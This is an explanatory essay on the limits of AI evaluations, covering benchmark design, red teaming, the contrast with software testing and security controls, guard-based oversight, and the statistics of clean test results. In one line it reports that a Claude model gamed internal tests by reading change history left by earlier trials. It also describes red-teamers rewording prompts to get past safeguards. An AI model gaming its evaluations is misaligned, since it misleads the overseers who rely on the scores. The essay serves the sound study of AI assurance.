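# What AI evaluations can and cannot guarantee

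## What an evaluation suite is and what it is asked to show

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks under stated conditions and scores what it does. An evaluation suite is a collection of these procedures that an organisation maintains over time and uses as a whole to support a decision, such as whether to put a new chatbot on the market or let a coding assistant work on a bank's servers. A suite may contain a few dozen questions or thousands of simulated office jobs. The developer's staff, a government institute or an outside firm may run it.

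People test these systems because they cannot tell from the code what the systems will do. The underlying models learn from examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections between simple processing units until the outputs improve, and that nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats "evaluation" as a contested umbrella term. In industry, "evals" most often means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. Others also count attempts to break a system and experiments with human participants. The broad sense is better for asking what tests can establish, because the same doubts apply to all of these methods.

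### One test item, taken apart

Suppose an airline is building a booking assistant from a language model with access to the reservation system. The assistant is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. In one item of the airline's evaluation suite, a customer wants to move a Friday flight to Sunday.

The task is the customer's request plus the conditions for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by four staff members at the AI developer Anthropic, sensibly proposes that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Tasks can miss that standard in small ways. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, noticed that a task could require the agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, while the scoring code looked in one particular place. A competent agent could fail by picking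 another folder.

The testers run the model inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, time limits and scoring code they supply. For the airline, this includes a mock reservation database and probably a second language model that plays the customer. The testers also have to reset everything between attempts, which they call trials. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier trials.

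Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They reword instructions the model misreads, allow it more reasoning before it answers, or give it better tools. The same model can perform very differently on the same task depending on elicitation, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to list the methods they used. But if testers refine their prompts on the same items whose scores they later report, the scores may overstate what the model can do. This is among the most common and consequential mistakes, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

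The scoring rule determines the mark for each trial. The airline's assistant may tell the customer that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a rule that checks only the conversation would wrongly pass it. A rule can also fail a good solution. On a flight-booking item from the benchmark τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the item as written. Testers mostly use a program to check results when a program can do so. For open-ended answers, they use human graders or, since those are slow and expensive, another language model with a written marking guide. When they use a model, they need to compare its marks with human ones on a sample.

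In an example from the same guide, Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found scoring code that penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose results depended on chance and could not be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic has an interest in its own model's score, but the faults it lists are specific.

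Finally, testers have to combine the marks into an aggregate score. An average over all trials describes typical performance. Testers can instead count an item as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds, or only if all ten do. For an agent that succeeds often but not always, the first count approaches 100% and the second falls towards zero, though both accurately describe the same behaviour. The first count is useful to a programmer who wants one working solution, while the second matters more to the airline's passengers, who need the agent to succeed every time.

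Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers assume and the way they sample. Testers can change the rate by changing any of the last four, without changing the model.

### Model and system

Customers use an AI system, and the model is only one part of it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers often build protection into the system rather than the model, for example a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful replies before they reach the user.

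So a test of the bare model leaves out the filter, and a test of the finished product gives little information about how the model would behave if someone later ran it without the filter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosting companies may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because they compress it or limit how much text it can take in. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, calls the wider difficulty "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* and says that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the final result.

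### Kinds of evaluation

Take one danger, break-ins to other people's computers, and consider what a tester might want to know about it.

A capability evaluation tests what the system can do when testers make it try. For example, they tell it to break into a vulnerable server, after removing its refusals as far as possible. A propensity evaluation tests what the system tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it an ordinary job in which breaking into the server would be a shortcut, and watch whether it does so. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the system's protections, such as filters and refusals, stop a determined user from getting help with an attack.

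The same output can mean different things in these settings. If the model refuses to attack the server, that is a good sign in a safeguard evaluation, but in a capability evaluation the testers learn nothing about the model's skill.

Red teaming is an open-ended attempt to make a system fail. It differs from a benchmark mainly in method, because red-teamers adapt to what they find, rewording prompts and following up on weak spots, while a benchmark presents the same inputs to every system. Adapting helps red-teamers find worst cases but makes it hard to produce comparable numbers. Bengio and colleagues note that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds all affect the results.

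A successful red-team attack does not show how much the harmful answer would help anyone. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could do with an ordinary web search. Uplift studies make that comparison by giving the same task to people with and without the AI system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the difference as one between "is the model capable?" and "is the model useful?" A weakness of uplift studies is that participants vary. CSET cites an early study on planning biological attacks, published by the research organisation RAND in January 2024, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Models have changed a great deal since, but variation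 between participants is still a problem.

### What people do with the results

Most evaluation happens during development, out of public view. Teams that have a suite run it after every change, so they can find faults before users complain and notice when fixing one fault causes another. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test item. The agent mostly fails the hard items, which give the team something to aim at. It should nearly always pass the others, so any drop in its score on them is a sign that something has broken.

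Developers also use evaluations to make release decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some developers set a release threshold, which specifies in advance the result that will trigger such a step.

Governments run evaluations and write rules for them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates general capabilities and dangerous ones in cyber, chemical and biological domains, according to NIST (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. NPR reported that six companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent external auditor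 or evaluator.

Buyers also read evaluation results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, and a buyer's purpose can change what counts as a good score. A company that screens job applications may care most about not missing strong candidates or about keeping weak ones out, and the best system for one aim may not be the best for the other. Results also reach the public. Developers publish them in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, and journalists and politicians quote them, though developers may give few details of how they reached a result.

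These uses require very different things from a test. A developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's can use a biased test, as long as the bias is the same both times. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can't rely on such a test, because it needs the score to indicate what the model could do outside the test.

### Four kinds of claim

Let X be any behaviour, wanted or unwanted. People use test results to support four kinds of claim about it, each harder to establish than the one before:

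1. The system did X once.
2. The system does X at a certain rate on tasks like these.
3. The system cannot do X.
4. The system will not do X in use.

It takes less evidence to show that something can happen than to show how often it happens. If a neighbour sees a dog clear a garden fence once, that is enough to show that it can. To say that the dog gets out on one afternoon in ten, somebody has to watch for many afternoons, and the figure then holds for afternoons like those.

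Now suppose the neighbour watches for a month and the dog stays put. That is decent evidence that the dog rarely jumps the fence, but poor evidence that it cannot, since it may have had no reason to. To test whether it can, someone has to put a steak on the far side, and then a rabbit if the steak fails. If the dog still stays put, there is some doubt about whether they found the right lure. The owners are going away for a week and want the fourth claim, which would follow if the dog could never jump the fence. But the steak trial tested only the dog and the fence as they were that day, and next week there may be a wheelbarrow against the fence for the dog to climb on.

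*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's safety framework that treats any one-time elicitation of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Real use also differs from testing because it can involve new tools, longer conversations, and users with ideas that no tester had. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. He also thinks that evaluations have produced some fairly strong evidence about current systems.

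Some benchmark designers rank claims by strength in a similar way. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, ties each higher maturity level of a planned benchmark for agents to a stronger claim about the system. At the lowest level, the claim is that the system "may be capable" of solving the task. At the next level, the claim is that it can solve the task, and at the level above that, that it will not act outside its intended task.

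### A chatbot and 520 prompts

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot before release with 520 prompts, each requesting something harmful, such as a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. AdvBench, a public benchmark that Kaur uses for comparison, has the same number of prompts. The developer sends each prompt once, in a fresh conversation, to the version customers will use, including its filter. A second model classifies none of the replies as harmful. This is a clean result, a test run in which the testers did not observe the harmful behaviour. The developer would like to announce that the chatbot is safe.

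The test record contains 520 replies that one judge considered harmless. The developer can use it to argue that the chatbot has a low rate of harmful replies to similar prompts. The developer can calculate how low a rate the record supports, but that rate applies to real use only if the 520 prompts resemble what customers and attackers will type. The developer has almost no evidence that the chatbot cannot produce harmful instructions. Nobody rephrased a refused request or switched the filter off, and the model may be capable of giving every harmful answer requested. Yet a reader of the announcement will most likely take "safe" in the fourth sense, as a promise about what the chatbot will do once millions of people are using it.

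## How evaluations differ from software tests and security controls

Finding that a chatbot gave no harmful answer to 520 test prompts is partly like finding that a program passed its tests. It is not like adding a security control, because the evaluation measures the chatbot's behavior without adding any protection against attackers.

### Testing against a specification

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with a specification of what the program should do, such as "add 20% tax to the price and round to the nearest penny". The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For the tax program, an accountant can work out fifty answers by hand in an afternoon, and checking the program against them then takes almost no effort.

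Engineers measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of its statements or branches that run at least once during testing. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point. High coverage is hard to reach. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* cites a study of a technique that generates inputs to make a program run code it has not yet run. On one component, the technique reached only 43% of the blocks of code and 36% of the branches. Even full coverage can miss faults, since a line that divides by a number can run correctly in every test and still fail when the number is zero.

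Engineers also keep regression tests, which they rerun after every change to catch bugs the change introduced or brought back. When programmers fix a bug, they usually add the input that exposed it to these tests permanently.

None of this shows that a program has no faults. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this limit in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), where he wrote that testing is a good way to show that bugs are present but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to prove their programs correct, and to develop the proof alongside the program rather than afterwards. Dijkstra knew that his rule had exceptions, according to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can try them all.

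Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all, so the tester tries some and has to infer how the program will behave on the rest. In other kinds of engineering, this is often reasonable. A bridge that carries a ten-tonne lorry will carry a nine-tonne one. But software is not continuous, as Jackson observes, and success on one input gives no information about a different but similar input. A calendar program may handle 28 February 2028 correctly and crash on 29 February because the programmer forgot about leap years.

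A program can also do what its specification requires and still cause an accident. Jackson gives the simplified example of an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they specified that the software should disable it unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway, the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn. The software therefore disabled reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway.

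### What a language model lacks

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems, and lists the assumptions of classical testing that hold less well for agents. The list is the paper's own synthesis rather than a measurement, but the airline booking assistant from earlier illustrates it.

The airline can specify exactly that the reservation must exist and the fare must be right. It also wants the assistant to pass customers to a human colleague when appropriate, but nobody can list all those situations in advance. Written principles for how a model should behave can also leave room for judgment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes one that Anthropic used to train Claude, which says to choose the less harmful of several answers but avoid any that are "too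 preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". A person can follow that principle, but two people may disagree about whether the same answer satisfies it, so testers can't rely on it to decide whether a test has passed.

Without a full specification, the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) is at best partial. It catches some wrong outputs but can't establish that an output is right. A database query shows whether an assistant made a booking, but somebody has to read the conversation to find out whether it misled the customer about the fee. A doctor who spends two minutes on each reply would need about two months of full-time work to check 10,000 medical replies, so testers often use a second model to grade them. Some conventional software, such as climate simulations, also lacks a practical oracle, but this is the normal case for chatbots.

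The tax program gives the same answer each time it receives the same price, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent's early choices affect its later ones. Mirto and colleagues point out that a code-repair agent given the same bug report twice may call different tools, or call them in a different order. A system that passes a test once may therefore fail it later on the same input, so testers have to decide how much variation they will accept. Testing researchers have long worked on this problem in programs that run on many machines at once, which can also behave differently from one run to the next.

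Engineers can test the tax program in a shop's billing system separately. If it works, and further tests show that it works with the other parts, they have good grounds for trusting the billing system. A chatbot has no separate refusal module that engineers could test this way. The system around a model has separate parts, but many failures come from how they combine. Suppose a hospital system extracts findings from a patient's record, rates their urgency and drafts a note. An error in the extraction passes unnoticed into the other two steps, each of which may work perfectly on what it receives.

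Code coverage is mostly meaningless for AI models. A model's code consists largely of arithmetic that runs on almost any prompt, so a single prompt such as "hello" would cover most of it. Testers would like to cover the range of topics, languages, tools and tricks that users will bring, but nobody has a complete list. For agents, they would also have to cover sequences of actions. Mirto and colleagues note that a test suite can exercise every tool call separately and still miss an agent making the calls in the wrong order.

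A language model may be easier to reason about than Jackson's discontinuous software because models tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. If a model refuses to write a phishing email, it will probably refuse a close paraphrase of the request too. But nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, and attackers look for them.

### What carries over

Of the practices used in software testing, regression testing carries over best to AI evaluations. The airline can notice that last week's assistant moved 96 out of 100 flights correctly and this week's moves 81, even without a complete specification. To tell a real drop from chance, it needs to use the same items and the same harness, and run enough trials. Because outputs vary, one failure on an item that passed last week may mean very little, so it is more useful to compare the two success rates.

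The old score also goes out of date as a baseline. If the agent has built up a memory of past customers, or the reservation system now returns dates in another format, last month's score was measured under conditions that no longer exist. Researchers seem to have neglected this problem. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 about how agents behave on their tasks.

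Passing a regression test is also weaker evidence of a repair in an AI model than in ordinary software. When a programmer fixes the leap-year bug, she can see in the code why the fix works for every leap year, and she keeps the test for 29 February in case somebody later undoes it. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse a prompt that used to get through can retest it and confirm that it now refuses that prompt, but the chatbot may still answer the same request in Portuguese.

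Ordinary tests still suit the conventional programs around the model, such as the one that looks up a reservation. Engineers can also check that two programs exchange data in the agreed format, make a tool time out on purpose to see how the agent responds (fault injection), and record which version of the model and of each tool produced a result. Mirto and colleagues consider all of these methods essential but say that none of them alone turns assurances about the parts into a claim about an agent's whole course of action.

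### Security controls

A security control prevents, detects or limits harm. For example, a password helps keep intruders out of a bank account, a program that flags unusual logins can detect those who get in, and a daily withdrawal limit caps how much they can steal each day.

An evaluation does none of them by itself. Testers detect something, as an alarm does, but it is a weakness in the system, usually one that nobody has exploited yet, and reporting it doesn't fix it. Similarly, a roadworthiness inspection keeps cars with worn brakes off the road because the law forbids people to drive a car that has failed. Without that law, the inspection would be just as accurate, but it would prevent an accident only when an owner chose to act on the result.

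The same goes for AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which compares AI developers' safety frameworks with traditional safety engineering, describes evaluations as a way to refine a model and identify where it needs risk controls. The controls are separate, for example a filter on the model's replies or protection against theft of the model. An evaluation becomes part of a control when somebody has to act on the result, say by delaying a release until the filter works.

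Evaluations and security controls are easy to confuse partly because the same software can serve in both. A developer may use a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, to score a chatbot's replies during an evaluation, which produces a number but doesn't block any replies. The developer may then put the same classifier between the chatbot and its users, where it blocks the replies it labels harmful.

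### Penetration tests and certificates

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires people to try to break into it, within an agreed scope and period, and report how they did it. Red teaming is the nearest equivalent among AI evaluations. In both, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had.

Weaknesses found in an AI model are harder to repair than those found in ordinary software. If a penetration tester reports that a server lacks a security update, the owner can install it and confirm that this hole has closed. When a red-teamer finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedies are further training, which may change the model's behaviour elsewhere, or a filter, which may miss the next variant of the prompt. Repairing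 many weaknesses also does not mean that few are left. Jackson says that many programmers make this mistake about ordinary software, and that finding bugs is evidence of more bugs to find.

Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence from penetration tests to support a useful claim, such as that faults of a certain type are absent, and not merely the claim that somebody carried out "penetration testing to such and such standard". The same demand applies equally to AI evaluations, where "We red-teamed the model for a thousand hours" is an example of the less useful kind of claim.

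Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Each certificate covers a product in a specific configuration against a specific set of threats. A document called the security target describes the product, configuration and threats, along with assumptions about the operating environment, such as that the administrators are trustworthy. A laboratory checks the product against this document. If a customer turns on a service that was off during the assessment, the certificate does not cover the new configuration.

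Jackson was scathing about the scheme, writing that Microsoft spent a fortune on certifying its operating systems although its own internal measures were cheaper and more effective. He also criticized the scheme for concentrating on security functions, such as checking passwords, when many attackers get in through functions that nobody had thought of as related to security.

Stating the scope exactly would still improve many reports of AI evaluations. Readers of the chatbot developer's announcement would learn more from "this version, with this filter, against single requests in English" than from "safe". But a certificate of this kind suits a product that doesn't change. A chatbot's developer may update the model every few weeks, and business customers add their own instructions and tools, so few of them would be using the configuration the testers examined.

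### A thermostat, a firewall rule and a chatbot

Suppose a thermostat program should switch the heating on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and otherwise leave it alone. The sensor reports temperatures from 0.0 to 50.0 in steps of a tenth of a degree, which makes 501 possible readings. The heating may be on or off at each reading, so there are 1,002 cases. A laptop can run them all in about a second, and a few lines of code can check the results. If the program's behavior depends on nothing else and every case passes, the tests have shown that it meets its specification, which makes this an exception to Dijkstra's dictum that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. The house may still be cold if the sensor is mounted above a radiator, because the readings will be higher than the temperature in the rest of the house.

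A firewall rule that blocks all logins to an office server from outside the office network is a security control, and it works even when nobody is testing it. An administrator can test the rule by trying to log in from home. The result is easy to judge because the specification is clear and the connection either opens or doesn't. But the test itself blocks nobody, and if a colleague later deletes the rule, earlier successful tests will not keep an intruder out. The rule also covers only logins from outside the network, so someone who sits down at an unlocked computer inside the office can reach the server without violating it.

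The chatbot's refusals are also a control, because they are there to keep harmful instructions from users. The 520 prompts test that control, just as the login from home tests the firewall rule. An administrator can read the firewall rule to see which connections it covers. The chatbot's tendency to refuse came from training, and nobody can inspect it to see which requests it covers, so the developer has to sample it with prompts and rely on a second model to judge the replies. Publishing the results doesn't change the chatbot's protection, but adding a filter in response to them gives it another control.

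| | What it is checked against | What a good result supports | Does it stop harm by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | A specification | The program is correct on the inputs tried | No |
| Penetration test | Attempts by hired attackers, within an agreed scope | These attackers did not get in | No |
| Common Criteria certification | Stated threats to one product in one configuration | The product met its stated requirements in that configuration | No |
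| Security control, such as a firewall rule | The events it should block, detect or limit | The control worked when somebody tried it | Yes, for the events it covers, while it is running |
| AI evaluation | Chosen tasks and a scoring rule | The system behaved this way on these tasks, in this harness | No, unless a decision depends on the result |

### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

If tests can't establish that a model is safe, one response is to rely less on the model. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical computer systems, develop this view at length in their 2024 report and put it more bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They distinguish "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means trying to build a wider system that stays safe when the model goes wrong.

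1. When failures could be disastrous, passing tests is not enough. Engineers also need to understand how a system works and how it fails, because the number of tests they would otherwise need is impossibly large.
2. Nobody understands large AI models in this way, since their behaviour comes from training and their inner workings are opaque.
3. So nobody can currently give strong assurance that such a model is safe in itself.
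4. A system can be safe even though one of its parts is unreliable, provided that an independent part checks it and can step in.
5. Engineers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and put their effort into independent checks, which they call guards.

Engineers have long experience with the fourth premise. Nuclear power stations have separate systems that shut down the reactor, and railway signals switch to "stop" when certain faults occur. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, apply the idea to a car. An AI system interprets camera images for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic and gives a smoother ride than simpler methods. A separate collision avoidance system uses radar or laser sensors and a few simple rules. If the AI misjudges a gap, the collision avoidance system can intervene. Frequent interventions may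 annoy the driver, but that is a reliability problem, which is much easier to tolerate than a safety problem.

Winther and Fredriksen discuss only systems that control physical equipment. This limit matters because radar can measure the distance to the car in front, but no comparable instrument measures whether advice is harmful. A guard for a chatbot usually has to interpret language, so it will probably contain AI as well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and recommend several layers of guards that sit outside the main model and differ from it. They claim only modest assurance for the result.

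Bloomfield and Rushby also have a fair complaint about how people currently use evaluations. An "existential risk" would call for more rigorous assurance than aircraft software receives, and for the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development. Yet developers address such risks with tests and red teams. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby regarded the existential threats as remote, which is much more contestable than their complaint, but the case for guards doesn't depend on that opinion.

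The argument is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because they are not part of a fixed wider system. The same agent may write software for one customer and answer letters for another, and its developer knows little about either. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with a much simpler product, an electric vehicle motor that one of them advised on. A manufacturer might fit the motor to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some other arrangement, and analysing it for every possible use was harder than analysing one actual design.

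Bloomfield and Rushby concede that assurance is impossible for general-purpose AI without knowing the application and its hazards, and that correct behaviour by a general agent is hard to specify or check. Two of their examples show why a guard works better in a known setting. A system built for medical advice has no need to ask its model how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can block such questions outright. A guard for a general writing assistant can't distinguish a user who wants an essay rewritten to improve her own English from one who wants to disguise someone else's work.

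Some harm also occurs when a model works well. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that malicious users might get help with a biological weapon from a research tool based on a language model. The wider system then includes the attacker's laboratory, where no one will install a guard. The developer can put a filter on its own service, but it needs some idea of what the model can do before it can judge how strong the filter should be, or whether to let people download the model and run it without one. A capability evaluation is one of the few ways to estimate what the model can do.

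Supporters of the safe-use argument can reply that even a general agent has to act through specific systems, which can be restricted. An agent that books travel needs a payment account, and a bank can cap that account at £500 a day without knowing what makes a good itinerary. An agent that edits files can work on copies. Rules like these forbid a few actions and leave the rest open, so nobody has to specify good behaviour in full. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask developers to provide interfaces through which application builders can attach their own guards.

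The reply works well for losses that somebody can cap or undo, but less well for harm that an agent causes by combining actions it is allowed to take. For example, an office assistant needs to read files and send email, and it can leak a confidential contract by doing one after the other. Catching that leak requires judging what the contract is and who should see it, which probably means using another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Nobody can read such a checker the way they can read a firewall rule, so much of the evidence that it is reliable would have to come from evaluations.

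## What a clean result shows about the rate of failure

The chatbot developer sent 520 harmful requests and got 520 harmless replies. School algebra is enough to work out how low a failure rate that result supports, if we assume that each prompt is a separate random draw from one pool of possible prompts and that the second model judged the replies correctly.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate, the share of prompts from that pool that would get a harmful reply. One prompt gets a harmless reply with probability 1 − p. Two prompts both get harmless replies with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n prompts all get harmless replies with probability (1 − p)^n.

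Suppose a chatbot would give harmful replies to 0.1% of such prompts, or 1,000 in a million. Its chance of a clean result on this test is then 0.999^520, or about 59%.

To put an upper bound on the failure rate, the developer can find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, the threshold statisticians usually use. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect.

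For 520 prompts, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about 5,700 harmful replies per million similar prompts. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test does little to distinguish these possibilities. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.57% or more, a clean result would occur at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. If one of the 520 replies had been harmful, the bound would have been about 0.9%.

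The table uses Kaur's figures to show how often systems with different failure rates would pass tests of different sizes. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to cut the chance of a false pass to 5%.

| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
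| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

Rare failures matter because so many people use these systems. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that language models answer billions of queries a day. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day and one in 10,000 is a harmful request like those in the test. If it fails on 0.1% of these requests, it gives a hundred harmful replies a day, yet it had a better than even chance of passing the test.

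### How far a clean result should change a belief

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident the developer should be after the test than before, which an upper bound doesn't show. Here the ratio is the chance of a clean result from a worse system divided by the chance of a clean result from a better one. If it is 1, the result doesn't help the developer decide which system they have. The closer it is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favours the better system.

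Kaur compares a system with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. The first case is a common harm, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, tested on 520 prompts. The worse system passes 0.5% of the time and the better one about 7%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.07. After a pass, a developer who initially thought the two equally likely should give the worse one a probability of about 7%.

If the two systems fail at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, they pass the test 59% and 77% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that the tested system is the worse one only from 50% to 44%. At rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a pass lowers it only to 49%, because both systems nearly always pass. A clean result on a test of this size is therefore strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

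Testers need a clean result on 458 prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards the better system when the worse system's failure rate is 1%, but on 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes, as an example, that testers can afford at most 100,000 prompts. A clean result on that many shifts the odds less than twofold for harms rarer than about 14 in a million. A developer with cheap automated prompts could run more, but ten times as many would only give the same shift for harms ten times rarer.

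Kaur also claims that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. If the worse system fails at a rate of 1%, it would produce about five harmful replies to 520 prompts on average, and the better one between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either average, so it also favours the better system, though less strongly than a clean result does. For rare harms, a single failure favours the worse system and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

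When testers have too few prompts to measure a rare failure, they can sometimes count a more common one instead. If the judge also flags replies that give partial help with a weapon, the rate goes up and a modest test can measure it better. But the result is then about partial help, and somebody has to argue that a system which rarely gives partial help gives full instructions even more rarely.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and Kaur assumed the harm rates in it rather than measuring them. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and a reader can check it on a calculator.

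### Prompts that come in families

The calculations so far treat the 520 prompts as independent, but test writers often start from a few dozen ideas and reword each one. If ten of the prompts ask for the same phishing email in slightly different words, a chatbot that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine. Those nine refusals provide less evidence about the failure rate than refusals of nine unrelated prompts would.

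Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones and the bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, they count as about 153 and the bound is about 2%. If all ten prompts in every family always get the same result, the 520 prompts count as only 52 and the bound is 5.6%.

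The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends that testers also fit a statistical model that includes the families. Both methods require knowing which prompts belong to the same family, and developers rarely publish that information.

Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the reported count is of prompts. Users receive responses, and Kaur notes that nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures.

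### Comparing two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which usually takes much more data than bounding one model's failure rate. Suppose the old model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%. On 520 prompts, the old model will produce about five harmful replies and the new one two or three. Chance alone can easily move either count by two, so the new model will sometimes produce more harmful replies than the old one on the same test.

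The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. According to Kaur, a test with 520 prompts has a power of only 23% in this case. To reach 80%, a common target, the testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model, over twelve times the 299 clean prompts needed to show that one model's rate is below 1%. The estimate treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Testers who give both models the same prompts may need fewer, because some of the variation between prompts then cancels out.

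A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is below the 1% limit, but it gets through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. A team that requires a clean result will therefore reject many models that meet its standard. To pass such models reliably, the team has to run more prompts and allow a few failures. The 299-prompt test works best for a model whose failure rate is far below the limit.

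### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors met these limits decades ago because their requirements are much stricter. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out the consequences in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion (10^-9) during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails.

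A tester who runs one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. With ten copies the wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. One failure is also poor evidence, because if a test rejects a good system 5% of the time and stops at the first failure, a system that fails ten times as often as allowed has a better than even chance of passing. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same total running time, 3 × 10^10 hours, for a test with no failures.

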